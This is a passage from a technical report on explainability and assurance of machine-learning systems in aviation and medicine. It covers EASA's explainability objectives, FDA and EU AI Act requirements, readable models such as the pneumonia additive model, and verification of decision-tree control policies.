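The need for the second kind depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, the AI adds to what a person perceives, and EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing flight-deck rules require. One of its examples is an enhanced display of nearby traffic, which is much like a runway outline. If the detector also advised the pilot to abandon the landing, it would probably reach Level 1B, where the AI helps a person choose an action and specific guidance on explanation begins. If it flew the manoeuvre itself under the pilot's oversight, it would be at Level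 2. At Level 3B, no end user remains to receive an explanation. EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every level.

For systems that need operational explanations, EASA sets out ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19. An explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. Its detail should suit the user's expertise and the time available. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, the crew should know beforehand, because this affects the airplane's performance. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent" explainability, because they can use it to interpret the system in flight.

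A better target for a specification than building trust is that pilots use correct outlines and reject incorrect ones, which an experiment can measure. EASA lists building the user's trust as one purpose of operational explanations, but a plausible, false explanation can build trust too. EASA also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust in the system, though it may be the most useful explanation a pilot receives.

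### Why learning assurance comes first

Machine learning removes much of the chain from requirement to code, and EASA proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. This means all the planned work used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model should meet its requirements, work on data outside its training set and tolerate disturbances. EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite and considers explainability impractical without it.

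Suppose the developers had trained and tested the runway detector only on summer images, and a faithful heat map showed that it relied on the painted runway numbers. Nobody could learn from the map what happens when snow covers the numbers. Someone would have to examine the data to notice that it contained no snow. Engineers look for such gaps as part of learning assurance.

Other parts of explainability depend on specification and testing. A program can warn that an image lies outside the operational design domain only if the developers have stated where the domain ends. A confidence score of 0.9 is informative only if tests on representative data show that about nine in ten outputs with that score are correct.

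EASA also expects explanation methods to help meet the objectives of learning assurance, and concedes that learning assurance alone may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. Because each supports the other, developers have to keep the two bodies of evidence separate. Their argument would be circular if they cited heat maps to show that the training data was adequate, and then cited the adequacy of the data to show that the heat maps were meaningful.

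EASA uses "operational domain" for the system as a whole and "operational design domain" for the part that contains the learned model. For the runway detector, the system's domain might be paved runways, daylight and clear weather. The model's domain has to express these conditions as parameters that affect the network's input, such as sun angle, haze, distance from the runway and blur. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that EASA leaves the tools and processes for defining these domains to developers, and they propose a table that records each parameter's range and distribution. When they applied their framework to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress stored data, the resulting domain was more detailed than in earlier work on the same application.

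### Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09

EASA's objectives for development and post-operations explainability follow much the same order as the four entries above. The right-hand column applies them to the runway detector.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Network engineers, certification staff, safety investigators |
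| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Engineers need to know why one airport produces all the errors |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods for explaining the model, its outputs or both | Heat maps of single images; pictures of what units inside the network respond to |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in its output | A score from 0 to 1 with each outline |
| EXP-05 | Have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain | A check on brightness, distance and camera angle |
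| EXP-06 | Have the system monitor whether its outputs stay within performance limits | A check for outlines that jump sideways between images |
| EXP-07 | Have the system monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level | A threshold below which the display removes the outline |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of these monitors in the recorded data | A time-stamped log of every alert |
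| EXP-09 | Provide means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Stored images, outlines and pilot actions |

Only EXP-03 requires methods that explain the model or its outputs. The next five objectives concern confidence and monitoring, and the last concerns records. An applicant could do excellent work on those six without learning anything about how the network recognises a runway.

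Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and support the absence of unintended behaviour. The last is the hardest to support, because an engineer can show that an unintended behaviour exists by finding that the detector relies on grass colour, but cannot rule out others by studying 500 heat maps and finding nothing.

For EXP-03, EASA refers applicants to *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks that it wrote with the aviation company Daedalean. The suggested methods for explaining an image model as a whole include visualising its filters and finding the inputs that most strongly activate its units. For single outputs, they include heat maps and simple local approximations. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. EASA uses "post hoc" only for explanations of a single output, but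 here the term also covers explanations of a whole model, such as filter visualisations.

EASA's definition requires explanations to be reliable, and under EXP-17 applicants should ensure that the explanations they give end users are valid. EASA suggests ways to meet each objective from EXP-11 to EXP-16, but not EXP-17. It also sets no test of faithfulness for the methods under EXP-03. An applicant who follows the objectives closely still has to decide how to show that an explanation is true, and a certifier has to decide whether the applicant's evidence is enough.

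#### Confidence and monitoring

Developers can use the detector's test results to specify a confidence indicator. Suppose they want the display to withhold at least 95 of the 100 wrong outlines and no more than 1 per cent of the 99,900 correct ones. If it only just meets both targets, it will show 98,901 correct outlines and 5 wrong ones, reducing the error rate among displayed outlines from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. It will also withhold 999 correct outlines, so about 91 per cent of the outlines it withholds will be correct.

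These totals don't show how high the error rate is at the single bad airport. Of its 500 images, 400 had correct outlines. If the display withholds 1 per cent of those, 396 correct outlines remain alongside the 5 wrong ones, an error rate of about 1 in 80. The specification should therefore set a limit for each airport as well as overall. Even the assumed performance may be impossible, because if the network is as confident about taxiways as about runways, no confidence threshold can separate them.

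The other monitors catch different faults. EASA wants EXP-05 to cover both the range and the distribution of inputs, because an image can be within every individual limit and still be unusual. For example, the training data might include low sun and wet runways but no wet runway under a low sun, where glare could hide the markings. Under EXP-06, a program might reject an outline that points in the wrong direction, but it would miss the error in our example because the taxiway runs parallel to the runway. Comparing the outline's position with an airport map could catch that error if the airplane's position were known accurately enough.

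#### Records for operators, developers and investigators

EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data. An airline uses it to monitor whether its crews are operating the system safely. The applicant uses it to look for deviations, including drift, which is a gradual change in operating conditions away from those assumed in the design. Safety investigators use it to reconstruct the events before an accident.

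Recording should start no later than the AI system does and continue until the system stops. For monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and the sequence of inputs and outputs during it. For investigations, the data should also show when communication between the system and the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did. An airborne system needs crashworthy memory that keeps data for long periods without power.

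Replaying the runway detector's decision also requires the trained parameters it was using. These are easier to identify if the network cannot change itself in flight, and EASA's later proposal would prevent such changes in safety-related systems.

### Which systems EASA initially excludes

For supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, EASA will not initially accept applications whose learned parts contain an item at assurance level A or B. These levels correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures in the earlier table. The equivalent limit in air traffic management excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no answers, EASA will initially accept only the lowest assurance level that still carries objectives, which is level D in aircraft. It cites limited operational experience and the lack of established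 ways to meet some of the harder objectives.

The limit also makes it feasible to gather the evidence by testing. For a major failure, with a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the formula from the first section gives 300,000 fault-free hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could accumulate that in one year, if conditions remained representative. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to accumulate the hours required for the catastrophic limit.

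Explaining a system does not move it across this boundary. In clear daylight, a pilot can compare the network's outline of the runway with the runway itself, so a safety assessment might place the network at level C. If the same network provided the only guidance in fog, a wrong outline could lead the airplane to land on an occupied taxiway. EASA's initial policy would then exclude the network, however well its developers could explain it.

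The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter than EASA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on EASA's proposals, it calls systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA accepts that people may not always be able to open the "black box", and asks applicants to address the remaining risk by other means. The pilots' position is strong where nothing independent can catch an error. But it would also exclude a daytime runway outline, a potentially useful aid, even though the pilot can see the runway. Trials would need to test whether she would notice a mistake in time.

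### What has happened since 2024

Applicants already encounter this guidance in certification projects. In its AI Roadmap 2.0, EASA reported that it was applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which add requirements to a particular project. The UK CAA took a similar approach in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* because, it said, the certification specifications for small airplanes did not adequately cover explainability.

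EASA later published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The NPA is a draft of detailed specifications, and Proposed Issue 03 continues the exploratory guidance.

The NPA turns the concept papers into a general framework for all areas of aviation. As EASA described it to Halldale, the framework still covers explainability and human oversight, and still limits criticality at first. Models must not keep learning in service, so developers must retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Organisations must also monitor performance and keep traceable records for investigations.

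Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) widens the technical scope to include Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit logic or knowledge). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, reports that the split between development and operational explainability remains. It also describes a new "net safety benefit" rule. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 allowed no reduction for items within the learned part of a system.

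Neither document was binding as of September 2026. Comments on the NPA had closed in March, but EASA had yet to publish its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The consultation on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August. An applicant would still have to agree project-specific conditions with EASA.

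### The FDA's test of independent review

In American medical law, explanation matters at a different point, in deciding whether some software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them.

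The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs the software needs. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and point out missing or unexpected data. Software for time-critical decisions is unlikely to pass the test, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time to review this information.

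A doctor can review the real basis for the pneumonia model's recommendation by reading the model's own calculation, whereas a second program's description might give a basis that the model never used. The statutory phrase "the basis for such recommendations" seems to mean the real basis, but the FDA's guidance sets no test for whether a description is faithful to the model.

Software that passes the test can fall outside the FDA's device rules because a professional is expected to check its recommendation, not because the agency has found it safe. Software that analyses medical images fails another of the four criteria, so a neural network that reads X-rays remains a device even with a perfect heat map.

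EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without checking it, the tool should be qualified according to the risk. Both agencies require less of the software because a person can check the result, so both policies depend on whether that person does. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and trials with clinicians provide evidence on how well this safeguard works.

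In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for software that remains a device. The principles advise developers to consider who needs information, what they need and why, and where, when and how to provide it. The agencies define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. This is mostly what this report calls disclosure.

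### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on explanation. Two apply to "high-risk" systems generally, which in the Act as passed in 2024 include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body.

Article 13 requires a provider to make such a system transparent enough that deployers (the organisations that use it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

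Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not prescribe one.

Article 86 gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A patient whose scan was read by AI could not rely on Article 86 if the software was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

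None of the three articles expressly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model's computation. Articles 13 and 14 come closest, because a false explanation could prevent people from interpreting an output correctly. A regulator could object on that ground, but the Act provides no measure of faithfulness. Under Article 86, a hospital might truthfully describe how it used a triage score in its decision without knowing how the network produced the score.

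These duties will apply later than Parliament and the Council originally planned. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act and the main aviation regulation, and the final amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the article depends on the classification of high-risk systems.

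These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the main aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take account of the requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wrote the NPA in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. An aviation applicant will therefore look mainly to EASA's rules, while a medical manufacturer will look to the Act itself and medical device law.

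### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

Satisfying a duty to explain does not by itself support the claim that a system is safe. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli examined how explanations can support such a claim, using the example of software that advises when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. They used explanation methods to produce evidence for a structured safety argument. They concluded that explanations are valuable in such an argument but are not sufficient to assure safety.

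An explanation can serve as direct evidence when the requirement concerns what influences the output. For example, the runway detector might be required never to move its outline to another strip because the grass changed from green to brown. An explanation that established this for every image in the operational design domain would be direct evidence that the detector meets the requirement. If it covered only 500 images, the strength of the evidence would depend on how well they represented the rest. The safety case therefore needs two claims, that the explanation shows no influence from grass colour and that it is faithful throughout the stated range, but developers often supply evidence only for the first.

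Explanations can also support validation, by helping experts judge whether the requirements are right. For example, an explanation might suggest that the ventilator software's advice depends heavily on how often nurses recorded a measurement. Measurement frequency could predict recovery well in one hospital, because staff measure sicker patients more often, but poorly in another with different routines. Doctors might then require the software to work under both routines. The explanation alerts them to a possible dependence, but they need their medical knowledge to judge that it is dangerous. If the software proves not to depend on measurement frequency, the new requirement may still be sensible, but the explanation no longer supports it.

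A third use of explanations is to find hazards. If a heat map suggests that the runway detector relies on approach lights, engineers can add "lights switched off" to the list of hazards and test it. The explanation need not be faithful, because the safety case will rest on the test. The developer should record that the heat map prompted the test, but should not cite it as proof that the hazard exists or that it doesn't.

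The same heat map could appear in all three places, but it would need different support in each. To argue that the detector is safe at airports without approach lights, the developer would rely mainly on tests at such airports. An account of which features the network uses might strengthen the case for airports outside the sample. If a reviewer showed that the account was unfaithful, the test results would still be valid, but the developer would lose the argument for extending them to other airports and would have to test more airports or restrict the system to those already tested.

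## How to check a model that people can read directly

When reviewers can read a model directly, they do not need separate evidence that its explanation is faithful, but they cannot always tell from reading it whether the model is safe. How much they learn depends on the model's form and size and on their knowledge of the subject.

### The main readable forms

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that a program tries in order until one applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. A reader can see within a minute that the list flags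 a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. This keeps the list short, but a separate rule for a condition that affects one patient in 200 could never be included, however deadly the condition, because the sum counts all errors equally.

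In a small *decision tree*, each path from the first question to an outcome works like one rule. Billa and colleagues limited the trees in their benchmark of readable models to a depth of six questions, so each tree can have at most 64 outcomes.

A *sparse score* adds up a few whole-number points. Physicians have written hundreds of such scores by hand, and algorithms can now learn the points from data. Rudin shows a five-item score for the risk of arrest within three years of release, in which a total of 1 means a 50 per cent risk and 2 means 73 per cent.

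A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is the probability that it happens. Each curve f takes one input x and returns a contribution, and b is a constant. The function g, called the link, puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be added. For risks, this scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scores are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models, so people can read all three in the same way.

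In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. An average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other contribution is zero, the total is −0.85, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30 per cent.

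Each curve shows how an input's contribution changes with its value. The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66 and then climbs steeply to 90. The researchers centred each curve to average zero over the training patients, so a positive contribution raises the risk above the baseline.

The model also includes terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as coloured grids. These terms make the model more accurate but harder to read. One grid shows that cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients, which the age curve alone does not show. To find the effect of age, a reviewer has to combine the curve with every grid that includes age.

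### What reading revealed in the pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

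The project also trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern arose because patients with asthma received aggressive care, usually direct admission to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same records.

The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without that input. They rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. The project instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let the researchers see the weight and change it.

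Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained their additive model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 terms for single inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. They repeated the comparison on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
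|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes, with more work | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

The model with the best AUC for pneumonia still contained the dangerous asthma term. The test patients came from the same records as the training data, so the test could not expose the problem. Correcting the term would probably have lowered the AUC slightly, so a developer who chose between the two versions by AUC would have picked the dangerous one.

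Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for an insurer, who needs to predict deaths under the care that patients receive. It becomes wrong when a hospital uses it to decide who receives that care. More data of the same kind would not validate the model for the hospital's use. That would require data on asthmatics who went without intensive care, which Caruana (2017) noted in a talk would be unethical to collect.

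The researchers said they could repair the model by removing the asthma term or by having experts redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Because the curves are centred, removing one does not bias the remaining predictions. Redrawing the asthma curve needs more justification, because the records mostly describe asthmatics who had intensive care and can't be used to work out how high the new curve should be. In a safety case, the developer would have to support that choice with other medical evidence.

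Reading the other curves revealed problems the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care too. The researchers proposed to investigate both effects and to edit or remove the curves if this explanation proved right.

The curve for heart rate revealed a fault in the data. The recorded rate was zero for 91 per cent of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the curve across that range. If a hospital then connected the model to bedside monitors that reported a healthy pulse as 75, most of its patients would fall in that range, even though the model had passed its test.

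### A triage score small enough to check completely

In this invented example, a clinic uses a score to decide which patients to refer to hospital. Being over 65 adds 2 points, low blood oxygen adds 3, and asthma subtracts 1. The clinic refers anyone who scores 3 or more. One requirement is that asthma must never stop a patient from being referred.

Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight kinds of patient. They form four pairs that differ only in asthma.

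| Over 65? | Low oxygen? | Without asthma | With asthma | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0, send home | −1, send home | Met |
| Yes | No | 2, send home | 1, send home | Met |
| No | Yes | 3, refer | 2, send home | Broken |
| Yes | Yes | 5, refer | 4, refer | Met |

The score fails for younger patients with low oxygen. This check covers every patient the score can describe, unlike a test on a sample. If one patient in 2,000 is a younger asthmatic with low oxygen, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such patient.

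Listing every case soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no inputs give over a million combinations and 46 give about 70 trillion. With an additive score, the reviewer can check the asthma weight instead. Asthma takes away one point whatever the other answers are, so only patients whose other points total exactly 3 can lose a referral because of it. If the weight were zero or positive, nobody could lose a referral because of asthma, no matter how many inputs the score had. In an additive model with pairs, the reviewer would have to check the asthma term and every grid that includes asthma.

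Setting the asthma weight to zero meets the requirement by making the two scores in each pair equal. Raising the referral threshold to 4 would also meet it, since the only remaining referrals would be patients who score 5 without asthma or 4 with it. But the clinic would then send home every younger patient with low oxygen, which the requirement is too narrow to rule out.

Even when asthma has zero weight, a sign of asthma can lower a patient's score. Suppose the score also subtracts a point from patients who use an inhaler, because most inhaler users in the records had asthma and received the same intensive care. A 50-year-old with asthma, an inhaler and low oxygen now scores 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and goes home. The model still meets the requirement as written, since changing the asthma answer alone changes nothing. To prevent this, the clinic would have to require that no *sign* of asthma stops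 a patient from being referred, and someone with medical knowledge would have to list the signs.

Deleting the asthma input and retraining could make matters worse, because training might shift the lost effect onto the inhaler input and give it a weight of −2. Caruana and colleagues warn that some curves change when developers add or remove inputs and retrain. Editing the asthma weight by hand leaves the other weights unchanged, so the reviewer at least knows what is left to check.

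### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues from cases like the pneumonia model that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons is the earlier objection that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to its model.

Even when an explanation agrees closely with a model, the two may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS. The linear model used race, and ProPublica inferred that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both in the data, so a linear model could use race to reproduce a score that does not. Rudin thinks this may have happened, but no one can check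 by reading COMPAS because it is secret. Her objection concerns only what COMPAS computes, and a score that does not use race can still affect racial groups differently.

Rudin also points to mistakes in ordinary use. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The three-rule list needs only age, sex and prior offences, which would reduce the figure to about 3 per cent, and she says it predicts arrests equally well. People can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who do not know this may not account for it separately.

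Rudin gives a reason to expect that a readable model can be about as accurate as a complicated one. A finite dataset often allows many models whose accuracy is close to the best available, and these may differ greatly in form. She calls this group the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though she admits that finding it can require a great deal of computing and expert effort. The argument also shows a limit of testing. Models with almost the same score can disagree about particular inputs, so the score alone cannot identify the safe one.

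Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. The most accurate models at the end were sparse.

Rudin considers two rules for regulators. The first would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The second would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The reporting rule would be easier to adopt in a safety case because it only adds a comparison. The prohibition would need a definition of equal performance, and two models with the same average accuracy may fail on different patients.

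Rudin, who has extensive experience, says she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The applications she lists are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, where the data often comes as tables of meaningful quantities, so it is unclear how far her claim extends to camera images and text.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) examined a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, which Billa and colleagues describe as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Several of the study's researchers had earlier compared five additive models with six traditional ones and found no strict trade-off, according to their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics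 Institute.

Billa and colleagues' own benchmark, published in 2026, compares readable models only with one another, so it cannot show how they perform against black boxes. An additive model built from boosted trees ranked first when the task was to predict a number, and plain linear models did poorly. On tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the additive model led only slightly, and most of the others were hard to tell apart. A developer can therefore often choose the form that is easiest to check for decisions such as whether to refer a patient. An algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train.

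Black-box models have also improved. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 models on 51 tasks with small and medium-sized tables. Some newer neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, which had long been a standard choice for such data. So a readable model that is as accurate as boosted trees may still be less accurate than the best black-box model.

A small average gap in performance between simple and complex models can also matter a great deal for safety. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose a trivial rule is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the best black box in 2 per cent. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of that improvement is wrong in 3.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the black box's error rate.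 Whether a hospital should accept this depends on how serious the extra errors are and how many of them reviewers could find and remove by reading the model. The paper sensibly recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much added complexity improves performance.

None of these comparisons covers images or language. A table column such as blood pressure has a fixed meaning, but a single pixel may show grass in one photograph and runway in the next. A reader would therefore learn nothing from a score that assigns points to individual pixels.

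Rudin's best evidence for images is a network she and her colleagues described in 2019. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and classifies the bird from a weighted sum of the similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A reader can check the sum and look at the matching parts. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and that calculation is opaque, so a reader cannot tell whether two throats match because of their markings or the lighting. Her other technical examples are rule lists and point scores. A developer cannot assume that a runway detector or a chatbot has an equally accurate readable replacement.

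Developers can sometimes use a network to turn the camera image into a few named quantities, such as position and speed, and a readable model to decide what to do with them. Reviewers can then check the decision rules by reading them, but they need separate evidence that the network's measurements are accurate.

### Turning a control policy into a tree that software can verify

Some readable models are simple enough in structure for software to prove things about them. A *control policy* is a function that chooses an action from the current state of a system, such as which way to push a cart. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a policy as a neural network and then replaces it with a decision tree:

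1. Train a network until it performs the task well.
2. Run it, and record the states it meets and the actions it chooses.
3. Fit a decision tree to these records.
4. Run the tree, whose mistakes lead it into new states, and record what the network would have done in each.
5. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the best tree.

VIPER gives most weight to the states where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state s is

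V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from that state, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. The minimum is taken over all the available actions, so the difference is the cost of the worst one. In the video game Pong, the choice of move hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it decides the point when the ball is about to land. A VIPER tree of 769 nodes played perfectly, using positions and speeds instead of pixels. An older method that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

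A decision tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and assigns an action to each. If linear equations can also describe the system's motion in each region, the policy and the motion can be written together as a set of linear inequalities. A program called a solver can then search for a starting state from which the system breaks a requirement. It either finds such a state, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

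Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong in which a single paddle keeps a ball from touching the floor. A tree of 31 nodes scored perfectly over 50 games. Fifty games without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, by the formula used earlier for fault-free records. The solver found a case in which the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth, and the ball could get past it.

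The researchers read the tree, found the poor decision and added a node that chose a safer action. Lengthening the paddle also fixed the problem. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always on its way up again within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a game of any length. It assumes that bounces lose no energy and that the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

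The original network did not make this mistake, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. Nobody knew whether the network had other faults. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, so an operator who wants that guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network.

In another task, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A tree with one question and two possible actions achieved a perfect score. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. *VESPA* (2026) confirmed this result but found unsafe states at later steps. Anyone can read a one-question tree in seconds, but they can't tell from the tree alone when the pole will fall, because that also depends on how the cart and pole move.

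*VESPA* describes the general limits of such proofs. Engineers need to know the equations of motion, and the effort grows with the size of the tree and the number of quantities that describe the state. *VESPA*'s own proofs cover a fixed number of steps, though it cites other work that handles an unlimited number. These conditions are easier to meet for a machine with well-understood mechanics than for a patient.

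Checking decision trees was much faster than checking networks. For five states in the full game of Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per state. A leading tool at the time for checking networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Later methods can prove some properties of larger networks.

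### Where reading stops helping

VIPER can also produce trees too large for anyone to review. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored about 4 per cent below the original network, and they reported no safety proof for it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can list the rules behind any single action of a deep VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree, so it is not simulatable in Lipton's sense. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance.

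A solver can handle many more nodes than a person, but it checks only the requirements that someone has written down. Nobody on the pneumonia project had written "asthma must not lower the risk" before the model learned the opposite rule. People found that fault because they could read the rules and knew some medicine. For a model too large to read, a developer has to think of such hazards in advance.

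Additive models can also become too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' model for hospital readmission had 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, a reviewer would need about 74 hours and would still have to remember how the terms interact. The researchers displayed the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. This helps a doctor check a single prediction, since usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient. It is less useful for verifying the whole model, because a dangerous term may rank low for every patient the reviewer examines.

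The meaning of each curve depends on the model's other inputs, as in Lipton's vaccination example. If a developer adds an input and retrains the model, reviewers have to reread all of it, including the curves they have already approved.

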